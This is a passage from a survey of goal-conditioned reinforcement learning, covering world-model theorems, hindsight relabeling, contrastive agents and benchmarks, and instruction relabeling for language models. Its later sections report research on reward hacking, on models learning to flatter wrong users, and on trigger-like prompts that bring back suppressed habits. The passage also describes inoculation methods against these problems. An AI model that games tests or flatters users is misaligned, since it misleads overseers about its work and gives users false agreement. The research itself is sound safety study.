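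Meta Motivo's training, however, favoured human-like movement. Tirinzoni and colleagues explain that when the vector is short, forward-backward training has little basis for choosing between policies and tends to collapse to a few that perform badly on useful tasks. They therefore added a large collection of human motion recordings to the training. A second network learns to distinguish the model's movements from the recorded ones, and the model is rewarded for movements that this network can't distinguish from human ones. The model is therefore probably most skilled at goals that a human body would pursue with human-like movements. An operator can specify any goal that the vector can express, but the designers had already chosen which behaviour the model would be good at. *BFM-Zero* (2025) is a later humanoid model that also relies on unsupervised reinforcement learning and accepts prompts.

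Zheng and colleagues found that training can also fail to settle on the right answer. F and the policy depend on each other, so each changes as the other is learned. In an environment with three states and three actions, the learned representations still had errors after 100,000 training steps. For example, the agent's value estimates didn't change correctly when the researchers rescaled a reward or added a constant to it, changes that should not affect the best policy.

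The proposed remedy, *one-step* forward-backward learning, predicts visits only for the policy that produced the data. Given a reward, the agent picks the action that would be best if it followed that policy afterward. In the three-state environment, this method's errors fell below one in ten million. But it solves an easier problem, since a single step of improvement may not lead to the best policy.

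The table shows average scores in five of the ten task groups that Zheng and colleagues used as a benchmark. The last column gives the best score among five other zero-shot methods. Scores for the first three groups are on a different scale from the rest.

| Tasks | Forward-backward | One-step version | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
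| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |

The one-step version was better than the original on average, by 24% according to the paper's abstract and by a factor of 1.4 according to its main text. Neither version did well at moving a cube to a goal. The best method on that task learns a measure of distance to goals, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that their own method is poorly suited to rewards for reaching a single state. An agent that accepts every reward function as input can therefore be worse at reaching goals than an agent with a narrower input. None of the agents in the benchmark trained on a single task, so we can't tell from the scores how far these systems fall short of agents that specialize in one.

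### From competence back to knowledge

With successor features and forward-backward representations, an agent learns about the world first and is given a goal later. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, an agent that can achieve many goals must have knowledge of the world, however it learned.

Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem completes a set of three inferences. Planning works out a policy from a model of the world and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues work out the model from a policy and the goals given to it.

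By a *world model* they mean an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities. A transition probability P is the chance that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities don't change. The agent can get from any state to any other.
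- The agent observes the full state and doesn't choose its actions at random.
- Goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences. Its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The number δ is the *failure rate*.

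The failure rate is relative to the best possible agent. If that agent would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

Given these assumptions, the policy alone determines an estimate of every transition probability. The error of the estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose the true probability P is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.1. For an agent that can handle goals of depth 11, the error is at most √(0.5 / (10 × 0.9)), or about 0.24. The estimate could then be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74, which is too wide a range for a useful model. At depth 101, the error is at most √(0.5 / (100 × 0.9)), or about 0.07.

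Even a poor agent must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. If an agent has a failure rate of 0.9 and its guarantee extends to depth 1,001, its model has an error of at most 0.07. But the theorem allows agents to be ignorant of rare events. If an event's probability P is 0.01, the bound at depth 101 with a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent might not know that the event can happen.

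### Either-or goals

The proof extracts the model by giving the agent goals with two incompatible parts. Suppose someone wants to know how often pressing a button opens a door. They could give the agent the following goal, where k is a number they choose:

- Either first take a step to the left, then press the button ten times in all, with the door opening at most k times.
- Or first take a step to the right, then press the button ten times in all, with the door opening more than k times.

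The agent has to commit with its first step, before it has pressed the button, so its choice depends on how often it expects the door to open. If the true probability is 0.7, the chances are as follows.

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

A perfect agent steps right when k is 6 or less and left when k is 7 or more. The switch at 7 gives the correct estimate of 7/10. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must switch at the same point, because it can choose the worse option only if that option is at least 90% as likely to succeed as the better one. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate would lie between 0.6 and 0.8.

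More attempts give a finer estimate but make the goal deeper. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for getting back to the button and pressing it and one for the result, and the first step adds another. Five attempts therefore make a goal of depth 11, ten make one of depth 21, and 50 make one of depth 101. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model. The agent needs to be competent only at the goals this procedure uses, which are a small fraction of all goals of that depth.

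### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With a maximum depth setting of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. For the most experienced agents, the error was 0.066 at a setting of 10 and 0.031 at 600. Once the queries were deep enough, the agents' experience appears to have been the main limit on accuracy.

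All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so they violated the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The procedure still worked well because they were competent on average. This is encouraging for using the procedure on real agents, whose worst-case performance is rarely guaranteed.

The experiment doesn't test the theorem's most surprising implication, which concerns agents that aren't designed to learn a model. The extraction procedure had access only to the agents' choices, but each agent was designed to learn an explicit model of the environment and use it to plan. A stronger demonstration would recover the probabilities from a network that learned only a policy.

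### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1, because n − 1 is then zero. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure could do better for one class of these goals. Even if an agent always chooses the action most likely to bring about a given result in the next step, its policy places no limits on the value of any transition probability.

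Such an agent only needs to know which action is best. If one button opens a door more often than another, the agent presses the better one, whether the two work 90% and 80% of the time or 2% and 1%. The formal proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, so the effects can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

Agents with longer goals need the actual probabilities because they have to weigh one uncertain plan against another. A robot that can either repair a machine in several steps or look for an engineer has to compare how likely each plan is to succeed, and knowing the best action at each step isn't enough for that.

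### Knowledge, use and separate specialists

The theorem supports the idea that competence can be separated from goals. An agent that achieves enough goals in an environment must have information that isn't specific to any of them, because the probability that a door opens, for example, doesn't depend on why the agent wants to go through it. With an accurate model of the environment, a planner could work out a good policy for any well-defined objective there, including ones the original agent never had.

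But someone else could do this planning with the recovered model even if the agent could not. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows it in any deeper sense. The agent's network might produce good choices in some other way, and the probabilities would still follow from those choices.

The theorem also doesn't show that one shared skill produces the choices. It applies to any policy that meets the conditions, and a huge collection of separate policies, one for each goal, could meet them. The information about the door would then be spread across the collection, and no single policy in it would contain all of that information.

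The theorem does not apply to an agent trained on a single goal. The procedure works by changing the goal and watching the first action change, and such an agent has no goal input to vary. It may have learned a good deal about its environment, or only a narrow routine that would be useless for any other goal. An agent that is competent at many long goals, however, cannot be ignorant of how the environment works.

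The knowledge is also specific to one environment. Transition probabilities describe what follows each action, but they don't determine which of two variables that change together causes the other. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for every goal in its environment but lacks this causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt had earlier proved that an agent needs such knowledge to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment. An agent therefore needs less knowledge to pursue a new goal in the same environment than to adapt to those changes.

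Whether an agent "has a world model" also depends on the definition. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the term surprisingly ambiguous and uses it for any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. By that standard, many policies contain a partial model of the world even if nobody could recover accurate probabilities from them. Zhu also treats it as normal for an agent to see only part of its surroundings, as a robot with a camera does. Richens and colleagues leave open what such an agent would have to learn about the things it can't see.

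The two theorems also leave out most existing goal-conditioned agents. The box-pushing arm has to bring about one state, possibly over many steps, so the negative result, which covers only immediate outcomes, doesn't apply. The positive result gives no bound for a single sub-goal, and it requires a finite number of states, while the arm's positions and speeds are continuous. The arm may well have learned a reusable model of how boxes move, but the evidence for that has to come from its performance on new targets.

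## How well one policy reaches distant and unfamiliar goals

A goal-conditioned policy accepts many more goals than it can reach. For example, an agent in a maze takes any pair of coordinates as input, including those of places it has never been near. Researchers test how far its competence extends by giving it goals further away than those it practised on, or goals it never practised on at all. In an early example, Schaul and colleagues tested goals in a held-out room. Later tests use larger networks and much longer journeys, mostly in simulated mazes and with simulated robot arms.

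### Why relabeling stalls on distant goals

Hindsight experience replay (HER) gives an agent successful examples only for goals it has already reached, and early in training these lie close to where it starts. *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation* (Ren, Dong and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a box-pushing task where all the targets lie on a line far from the box. At first the arm only nudges the box, so the relabeled goals cluster around the starting position. The network learns to make these short pushes well, but has to extrapolate from them to reach the line.

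If the agent's guess is roughly right, the box moves a little further, the next relabeled goals are a little further out, and the practised region grows. If the guess is no better than chance, the agent has to reach the target by accident. Lyu and Sato (2024) state in *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* that the likelihood of this falls exponentially with distance. They don't measure the decline, but a simple case shows why it can be so steep. If a route passes through a series of junctions with two exits each, and a wrong exit ends the attempt, a random agent gets through ten junctions about once in 1,000 attempts and through twenty about once in a million.

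Most environments let an agent turn back, but its chance of reaching a distant goal by acting at random can still be close to zero. In *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024), a random policy made 600,000 attempts at each of three robot-arm tasks, such as putting a peg in a hole, and never succeeded.

Methods that imitate relabeled attempts have a similar gap. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *GCHR* that if no recorded attempt went from a certain state to a certain goal, there is no action to imitate. To address this, they push the policy toward the actions it would take for other goals it has visited, since some of those may lie on the way.

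### Choosing goals along the way

Ren and colleagues' method, hindsight goal generation, changes which goals the agent pursues while it gathers experience. The program requests intermediate goals that the agent can nearly manage and that lead toward the desired ones. The method rests on an assumption that similar goals have similar values, so that moving a goal by one unit of distance changes its value by at most some number L. It follows that

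average value of desired goals ≥ average value of intermediate goals − L × distance between the two sets

The right-hand side is high if the intermediate goals are both achievable and close to the desired ones, so the program looks for goals that make it as high as possible. It considers only positions that the agent has already reached, and takes at most one from each attempt so that the goals don't all come from a single lucky run. For attempts from the same starting position, it matches each desired goal with a reached position that keeps the following cost low:

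cost = distance from the position to the desired goal − (value of the position as a goal) / L

Suppose the target is 10 centimetres away and L is 5. The box has once travelled 3 centimetres toward the target, and that position has a value of −2 as a goal. It has also once travelled 6 centimetres, but the agent can rarely repeat this, so that position has a value of −20. The program scores each position by subtracting its value divided by L from its remaining distance to the target, and requests the position with the lowest score. The 3-centimetre position scores 7 + 2/5 = 7.4 and the 6-centimetre position scores 4 + 20/5 = 8, so the program requests the 3-centimetre position. If practice raises the value of the 6-centimetre position to −10, its score falls to 6 and the program requests it next.

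Ren and colleagues report that their method needed substantially less experience than HER on a range of robot-arm tasks. However, it measures distance in a straight line, so in a maze the reached position closest to the target might be on the wrong side of a wall. Another method, MEGA, which Lyu and Sato build on, avoids this problem by setting the agent goals in rarely visited areas until it can reach the desired goals, but the agent also practises in areas that don't lead to them.

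### Learning which states follow an action

An agent could judge its progress better if it knew which states its actions tend to lead to. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to learn this without any rewards. Each training example has three parts:

1. a state and an action from the replay buffer;
2. a state that the agent reached later in the same attempt;
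3. a later state from a randomly chosen point in the data, which usually has nothing to do with the first state.

The gap between the first two is random, with short gaps more likely than long ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, it averages 100 steps. The network learns to give a high score to the state that really followed the action and a low score to the random one. The score is a dot product, φ(s, a) · ψ(g), much like the one in a universal value function approximator, and the loss for each example is

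−log σ(score of the true later state) − log(1 − σ(score of the random state))

where σ converts a score into a probability between 0 and 1. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the score becomes

log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)]

Here p(g | s, a) is how often goal g follows action a in state s, with visits further in the future counting for less, and p(g) is how often g appears among all later states. Suppose the mail room makes up 1% of later states overall, 4% of those that follow a left turn and 0.5% of those that follow a right turn. The scores are log 4 ≈ 1.39 for left and log 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for right, so a robot heading for the mail room should turn left. The 1% is the same for both turns, so it doesn't affect the choice.

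Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, apart from this constant, the exponential of the score is a value function for reaching the goal. Relabeling began as an addition to other algorithms, but this result means it can be a learning algorithm by itself. Used this way, it also avoids HER's hindsight bias, because the training examples reflect both how often an action leads to a state and how often it doesn't.

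Another weakness of the score is that the 4% comes from attempts with all sorts of goals, and a robot that was trying to reach the mail room would get there more often. The researchers' proof that the policy improves requires discarding attempts in which the agent would have acted very differently if it had been pursuing the goal it reached. In practice, discarding them sometimes made performance worse, so the researchers kept them in their main experiments.

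When the agent received exact positions, the contrastive method was the only one tested that learned to move an object from one bin to another, and it did better than an agent with HER on two pushing tasks. Trained on fixed data from a four-legged robot, it succeeded in 49% and 54% of attempts in two versions of the largest maze, compared with 32% and 37% for goal-conditioned imitation and almost none for a Decision Transformer. However, a model that predicted future positions directly did better than the contrastive method at learning a simple U-shaped maze by trial and error.

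### Deeper networks

Most reinforcement learning networks have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers, using shortcut connections and other techniques that keep very deep networks trainable. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, that an agent spent near its goal in five of their ten tasks.

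| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, easy pushing task | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged robot, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Four-legged robot, long winding maze | 1 | 61 |
| Humanoid, no maze | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The last row shows the largest relative gain in the study, more than a thousandfold, but the humanoid still spent only about 6% of its time near the goal. It spent part of the remaining time travelling there, so these scores are not success rates.

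Performance often jumped at a certain network depth instead of rising gradually. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself toward the target, and with 16 it walked there. With 256, it learned to vault over a wall in its way. The humanoid could receive the same goals at every depth, so the range of goals an agent accepts shows little about how many it can achieve.

One possible reason for the improvement appeared in a maze where the robot has to start by moving away from its goal. The 4-layer critic gave high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall between them, while the 64-layer critic's values followed the corridor. Deeper networks also gathered better experience. In one experiment, a deep and a shallow network both learned from data collected by a single agent. The deep network did much better than the shallow one when that agent was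 deep, but both did badly when it was shallow.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether deeper networks help an agent reach goals further away than any it has practised. They trained a four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze with goals at most 3 units from where it started, then tested it on goals up to 6 units away. The 4-layer network reached only the nearest test goal, 4 units from the start. The 16-layer network did moderately well, and the 64-layer network sometimes reached the furthest goal, which required combining what it had learned from shorter journeys.

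These gains depended on the contrastive method. HER combined with standard value-based algorithms did no better with more than 4 layers, and sometimes did worse. Deeper networks also took longer to train, with training time in the humanoid's U-shaped maze rising from about 3 hours with 4 layers to 134 hours with 1,024.

### Requesting only one goal

Andrychowicz and colleagues found that an agent learns faster if it trains on many goals, even if only one of them matters. Liu and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. They tested a contrastive agent on four tasks: putting a lid on a box, moving a block between bins, inserting a peg into a hole, and finding the way through a spiral maze. On each task, they gave the agent the same hard goal in every attempt, with no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals.

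The first success came after an average of 3,197 attempts for the lid, 9,329 for the block, 11,724 for the maze and 15,895 for the peg. Before that, the arm had learned to move its hand to different places, then to push the object, and then to pick it up. This agent succeeded considerably more often than one given a range of human-designed goals from easy to hard. Agents from separate training runs found different solutions. One flicked the block over the edge of the bin, while another lifted it and set it down gently.

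The agent nevertheless trained on many goals. It was given only one goal while collecting data, but the critic learned about every state the agent had reached, and the policy was trained to choose actions for goals drawn from those states. When Liu and colleagues trained the policy only on the hard goal, the agent did worse. The experiment therefore shows that nobody has to supply a variety of goals in advance, and it supports the earlier finding that learning about many goals helps an agent reach one.

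The choice of algorithm again mattered greatly. An agent with HER rarely reached the hard goal, and the contrastive agent lost its advantage when its critic was a single network instead of a dot product of two networks' outputs. Liu and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why the method explores so well. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* offers a partial explanation: the learned representations act as a hidden reward that encourages the agent to explore until it reaches the goal and then to repeat what worked.

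When the researchers requested an impossible goal in a maze, the agent seemed to head for it and got stuck after visiting relatively few places. The researchers measured success only on the requested goal, so it is unclear how many other goals the trained agents could have reached on request.

### Tests on fixed data

Earlier tests of goal-conditioned agents on fixed data often used only one goal, because they borrowed tasks designed for ordinary agents. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with 85 datasets that tests agents on five goals in each environment. Each goal is a complete state of the environment, and the agent learns only from recordings. Some maze datasets contain long journeys, and others only journeys of at most four squares. An agent trained on the short journeys has to stitch together up to eight pieces to reach a test goal.

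The table shows the success rate, in percent, of the best of six methods in each case.

| Body and recordings | Medium maze | Large maze | Giant maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, long journeys | 82 | 86 | 68 |
| Point, short journeys | 80 | 84 | 50 |
| Four-legged robot, long journeys | 96 | 91 | 65 |
| Four-legged robot, short journeys | 94 | 67 | 2 |
| Humanoid, long journeys | 89 | 49 | 12 |
| Humanoid, short journeys | 88 | 28 | 3 |

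Having to join short recordings into longer routes barely affects the four-legged robot's success rate in the medium maze, but in the giant maze it reduces the rate from 65% to 2%. The layout can't be the only obstacle, since an agent that is just a moving point still reaches half its goals there after learning from short recordings. A body with legs needs more steps to cover the same route, up to about 3,000 for the humanoid, and has to keep its balance throughout.

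Success rates also fell as robot-arm tasks grew longer. The best method arranged one cube correctly in 68% of attempts, two in 40%, three in 4% and four in none. In a scene with a drawer, a window and locks, where a task can require eight separate actions, the best success rate was 51%.

The best method also varied from task to task. For the legged robots, it was usually one that first chooses a nearby subgoal and then acts to reach it. That method solved only 12% of the smallest button puzzles, while another solved 95%. A method that learns distances was the best at guiding the point through the large maze, at 86%, but it succeeded only 4% of the time in a maze of the same size with teleporters that lead to random places, where another method reached 45%. Park and colleagues note that methods that assume a deterministic world overestimate their chances when outcomes depend on luck, the same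 problem that affects HER and return-conditioned models.

All of these scores date from the benchmark's launch, and newer methods may do better. Park and colleagues also deliberately made some tasks hard to leave room for improvement. But using a larger network doesn't reliably raise scores. When Wang and colleagues increased their contrastive agents from 4 to 64 layers on three OGBench datasets, performance fell sharply on two and rose slightly on the third. This is partly because a deep network can't gather better experience when the data are fixed. That can't be the full explanation, though, because their deep learner had done better even with data from another agent. Depth did help goal-conditioned imitation on one dataset of short journeys.

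Some recent results on OGBench do not measure the range of goals that one policy can reach. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026), for example, uses a version of the benchmark in which each task has a single fixed goal, so an agent could do very well with a separate policy for every goal.

### Which goals are within reach

Distance is the clearest limit on which goals a single policy can reach. One policy can reach most goals in a medium-sized maze, even when it controls a complicated body. The methods in OGBench's original comparison mostly failed to reach goals that take thousands of steps or several operations on different objects. Deeper networks have considerably extended the range of agents that can gather their own experience, but in the longest mazes these agents still spend little time at their goals.

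Some goals are unfamiliar only in combination with the starting point. In Wang and colleagues' test, the robot could have practised reaching the distant goals from nearby, and deep networks often reached them from farther away. Other goals are arrangements that appear nowhere in the data. OGBench tests this with a grid of buttons, each of which changes its own colour and that of its neighbours. A robot arm learns from recordings of random presses and then has to produce a requested pattern. The best success rate was 95% on a grid of 9 buttons, 26% on 16 and 14% on 20. The recordings may well have included most of the 512 possible patterns of 9 buttons, but 20 buttons have about a million. Larger grids can also require more presses, so distance accounts for part of the decline.

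The kinds of goal are much less varied, since every goal in these experiments is a state to reach. Touati and Ollivier's zero-shot agent could also take instructions to avoid certain places on the way, but a policy whose only goal input is a state cannot receive such an instruction, however deep its network. The tests therefore cover a wide range of difficulty within one narrow class of goals. Within that class, failures mostly occur when the task is long, the body is hard to control or the data has gaps, all of which would make a goal harder for any agent that pursued it.

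## Goals given in words to language models

Companies train language models to follow instructions, so an operator can tell one to do almost anything that can be put into words, such as to stay out of a certain corridor on the way to its destination. The instruction specifies the goal, as the three coordinates did for the box-pushing arm.

### An instruction as a goal

In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a goal-conditioned policy. Each goal is an instruction, such as a request to give the sentiment of a sentence. The state is that sentence plus whatever the model has written so far, and each action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word).

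This goal space is far larger than any set of positions. Text can describe goals about past events, things to avoid and trade-offs between several aims, and a single sentence can state Bostrom's example of counting the grains of sand on Boracay. As with the humanoid in the maze, it is much easier for a model to accept a goal than to achieve it.

Unlike the arm's tasks, text tasks have no built-in test of success. A program can check whether a box is within seven centimetres of a target, but a person or another model has to judge whether a letter is tactful.

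More importantly, training also gives a language model standing preferences that are not in the prompt. The arm's reward depended only on the goal it was given, so the arm had no incentive to prefer one target over another. Language models often learn from examples or ratings that also reward behaviour the prompt does not ask for. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on conversations in which a user proposed a solution to an arithmetic problem and was always right. The model learned to solve such problems, but also to agree with users who were wrong, even though no prompt had told it to flatter them. Developers also create standing preferences on purpose, for example when they train a model to refuse harmful requests.

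A language model's behaviour therefore depends on both the instruction and tendencies that persist across instructions. If it fails to follow an instruction, it may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and a trained tendency not to use it.

### Rewriting the instruction to fit the result

Hindsight relabeling is simple for a robot arm moving a box, because the program only has to copy the box's final position into the goal. It is harder for text, because it requires writing an instruction that the output satisfies.

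Zhang and colleagues' method, *hindsight instruction relabeling*, avoids most of this difficulty. The model first answers questions with some randomness, so that it tries different answers. A program checks each answer, replaces the instruction with one that the answer satisfies, and trains the model to give that answer to the new instruction. For example, if the model counts five fruits in a list of six, the program changes the instruction to a request for a wrong answer.

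The training loss includes a term that stops the model from ignoring the instruction:

−log [p(output | its own prompt) / sum of p(output | each prompt in the batch)]

Suppose a batch has two prompts, and an output has a probability of 0.2 with either of them, so the choice of prompt doesn't affect it. The loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the probability falls to 0.02 with the wrong prompt and stays at 0.2 with the right one, the loss falls to about 0.10. Srivastava and colleagues had found a similar problem with requested returns, which had little effect on their network until they changed its design.

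Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 12 reasoning tasks with FLAN-T5-large, an early instruction-following model. They compared it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with training the model to imitate only its correct answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on questions held out from training.

| Task | Before training | PPO | Correct answers only | Relabeling | Training on the answer key |
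|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track three shuffled objects | 29 | 35 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Track five shuffled objects | 16 | 16 | 16 | 61 | 17 |
| Count objects | 31 | 33 | 57 | 65 | 70 |
| Sort words | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 27 | 35 | 56 | 68 | 64 |

Individual scores may be unreliable. With seven objects to track, a smaller version of the model scored 68% after relabeling, while the larger one scored only 43%.

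These gains are little evidence of whether one model can pursue many goals. Zhang and colleagues trained on one task at a time, and the new instructions varied only with whether the answer was correct. The method is therefore closer to a return-conditioned model with two possible returns than to a robot arm with many targets. They suggest that, with a finer score, an instruction could specify an answer that ranks at about the 75% level of the training data.

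### Relabeling for agents that use tools

Later methods write new tasks for *language agents*, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of an agent that compares seven suppliers but picks one just above the price limit. The run fails the original task but is a good demonstration of the same comparison with a slightly higher price limit.

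AgentHER processes each failed run in four stages:

1. It classifies the failure and discards runs with serious errors, such as invented observations.
2. It lists what the agent actually achieved and observed.
3. One language model writes a new instruction that the run satisfies, and a different model checks it. Normally both must be confident that the two match.
4. It converts the accepted pairs into training data.

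The agent's actions stay the same, as in the original algorithm. The training data also include comparisons that teach the model to treat a run as a better match for its new instruction than for its old one.

Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs on 612 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and tested the trained models on 200 other tasks. The table shows success rates in percent.

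| Training data | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 8.2 |
| Failed runs with their original instructions | 18.0 | 13.9 |
| Successful runs only | 22.3 | 17.8 |
| AgentHER | 29.9 | 26.5 |

All the runs came from GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, so the other models improved by learning from its failures. Human raters judged 97% of a sample of the accepted instructions valid. The new instructions also covered three kinds of task absent from the successful runs, such as comparing price ranges.

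Part of the gain doesn't seem to depend on suitable instructions. When Ding gave the failed runs random instructions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 20.4%, more than it did when trained on successes alone. Accurate instructions added 6.1 points. The results come from a single author and from models well behind the current frontier. But the test tasks were new to the models, so the gain isn't just memory of particular tasks.

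Because AgentHER learns by imitation, it can copy detours along with useful actions. Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, let the language model rewrite the actions as well as the goal. In one example, an agent in a grid of rooms failed to pick up a grey key but had seen a grey star on the way. The model wrote a short plan for fetching the star and saved it in a text memory for later attempts, without changing its weights. If the memory already held a plan for the same goal, the model kept the shorter one.

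This method, called ECHO, earned 80% more reward in the grid than an agent with no such memory. The plans are partly guesses, since nobody has carried them out, but the agent succeeded with 34 of the 40 that Hu and colleagues gave it to follow. In a second test, where the agent had to gather information from simulated colleagues, ECHO needed fewer messages than the basic agent but was less accurate than a simpler method that writes general notes about each attempt.

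*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) also uses relabeling to build a store of written knowledge. A failed run produces a note about what went wrong, and the same run relabeled with a task it satisfies produces a note about what to do. In all these methods, the same run can be a failure or a success depending on the instruction, which supports the idea that much of what an agent learns is useful for more than one goal. But the methods are limited to goals that a language model can recognise.

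Training can also change the instruction before the attempt. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) describes its method as the mirror image of hindsight experience replay. The method changes the prompt so that the model can solve a problem it would otherwise fail, then uses importance sampling to correct the training update for the original prompt.

### Requesting the behaviour that nobody wants

*Inoculation prompting* changes the training prompt for a different purpose. Suppose a company has examples that teach a useful skill but also contain a bad habit. The company adds a request for the bad habit to the training prompts and leaves that request out when the model is in use. It hopes the model will learn to show the habit only on request.

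In their main experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B, a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, on programming problems. Each problem came with one test, and every solution in the training data passed it by returning a fixed value instead of solving the problem. This is a form of *reward hacking*, getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They added instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to the training prompts. After training, they asked the model for ordinary solutions and checked each one against the visible test and two hidden ones.

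All four inoculation prompts led to more correct solutions and less hacking than training on the same data without them. With two of the four, the model solved more problems than before training, although none of its training examples was a real solution. When half of the examples were correct, all four prompts had this result. Wichers and colleagues think the model learned to follow instructions and write valid code from the hacked examples without learning to hack. Four unrelated instructions, such as a request not to write in C#, worked much worse, so changing the prompt alone doesn't explain the effect.

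Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give an even simpler demonstration in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on responses that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When they added one sentence to the training prompt stating that the model always speaks Spanish, only the capitals generalized, and the model still answered in English.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) explains the effect as "explaining away". The push that training gives to a response y depends on

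log [q(y) / π₀(y | prompt)]

where q(y) is the response's probability in the training data and π₀ is its probability under the model before training. Suppose every training example contains a hack. If the model would hack 1% of the time with an ordinary prompt, the push is log(1/0.01), or about 4.6. If a request for hacking raises the rate to 80%, the push is only log(1/0.8), or about 0.22. The prompt already accounts for the behaviour, so training has little left to change.

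This suggests that prompts which bring out the bad habit more strongly should also inoculate better. In four comparisons, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly a prompt brought out the habit and how well it inoculated. In the main experiment, however, inoculation worked even though none of their prompts made the original Qwen-2 model hack, so explaining away can't fully account for the effect.

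Wichers and colleagues cite hindsight experience replay as related work but don't describe their own method as relabeling. The two methods are clearly similar, since both keep the behaviour and change the instruction to match it. They differ in that the arm benefits from practice at its substitute targets, while the developer who inoculates a model never intends to use the substitute prompt again.

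Recontextualization is closer to relabeling, since the model learns from its own outputs. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) generate responses with prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then train the model on them as though the prompts had permitted it. They report less flattery and less cheating on code tests. Unlike hindsight relabeling, this method deliberately makes the instruction describe the behaviour less accurately, so that the model learns to behave well even when a prompt permits misbehaviour.

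### Habits that return on request

Inoculation makes a habit depend on the prompt but doesn't necessarily remove it. It made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to show the unwanted behaviour on request. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the habit returns most strongly with prompts that put the network in an internal state similar to its state during training. These prompts need not look much like the original.

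The model also doesn't always respond to the prompt's meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a made-up word that marks a setting where bad behaviour is expected. Prompts that negated the training instruction often still produced the bad behaviour, so the word was acting more like a switch than like part of a sentence. A robot arm that receives its goal as three coordinates doesn't have this problem, but a model that receives its goal in words may respond to the words and not to the goal they express.

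*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites evidence that training with a fixed prompt can also make good traits depend on that prompt, and proposes using ordinary prompts for any available clean examples.

Harder cases seem to require a more exact description of the behaviour. The LessWrong post *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* describes trying inoculation on a dataset of realistic reward hacks, where simple prompts did not cleanly reduce the resulting misbehaviour. The only prompt that worked borrowed heavily from the one used to generate the data. This is a single informal report, but it fits the parallel with relabeling, where an instruction that doesn't match the behaviour is also of limited use.

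These experiments show that a model can learn a skill from examples without adopting the aim that the examples serve. This is evidence that training can separate competence from objectives, at least for habits that someone can name in advance. The evidence for control after training is weaker, since an unexpected prompt can bring back an objective that the developer meant to exclude.

### Drift and half-hearted pursuit

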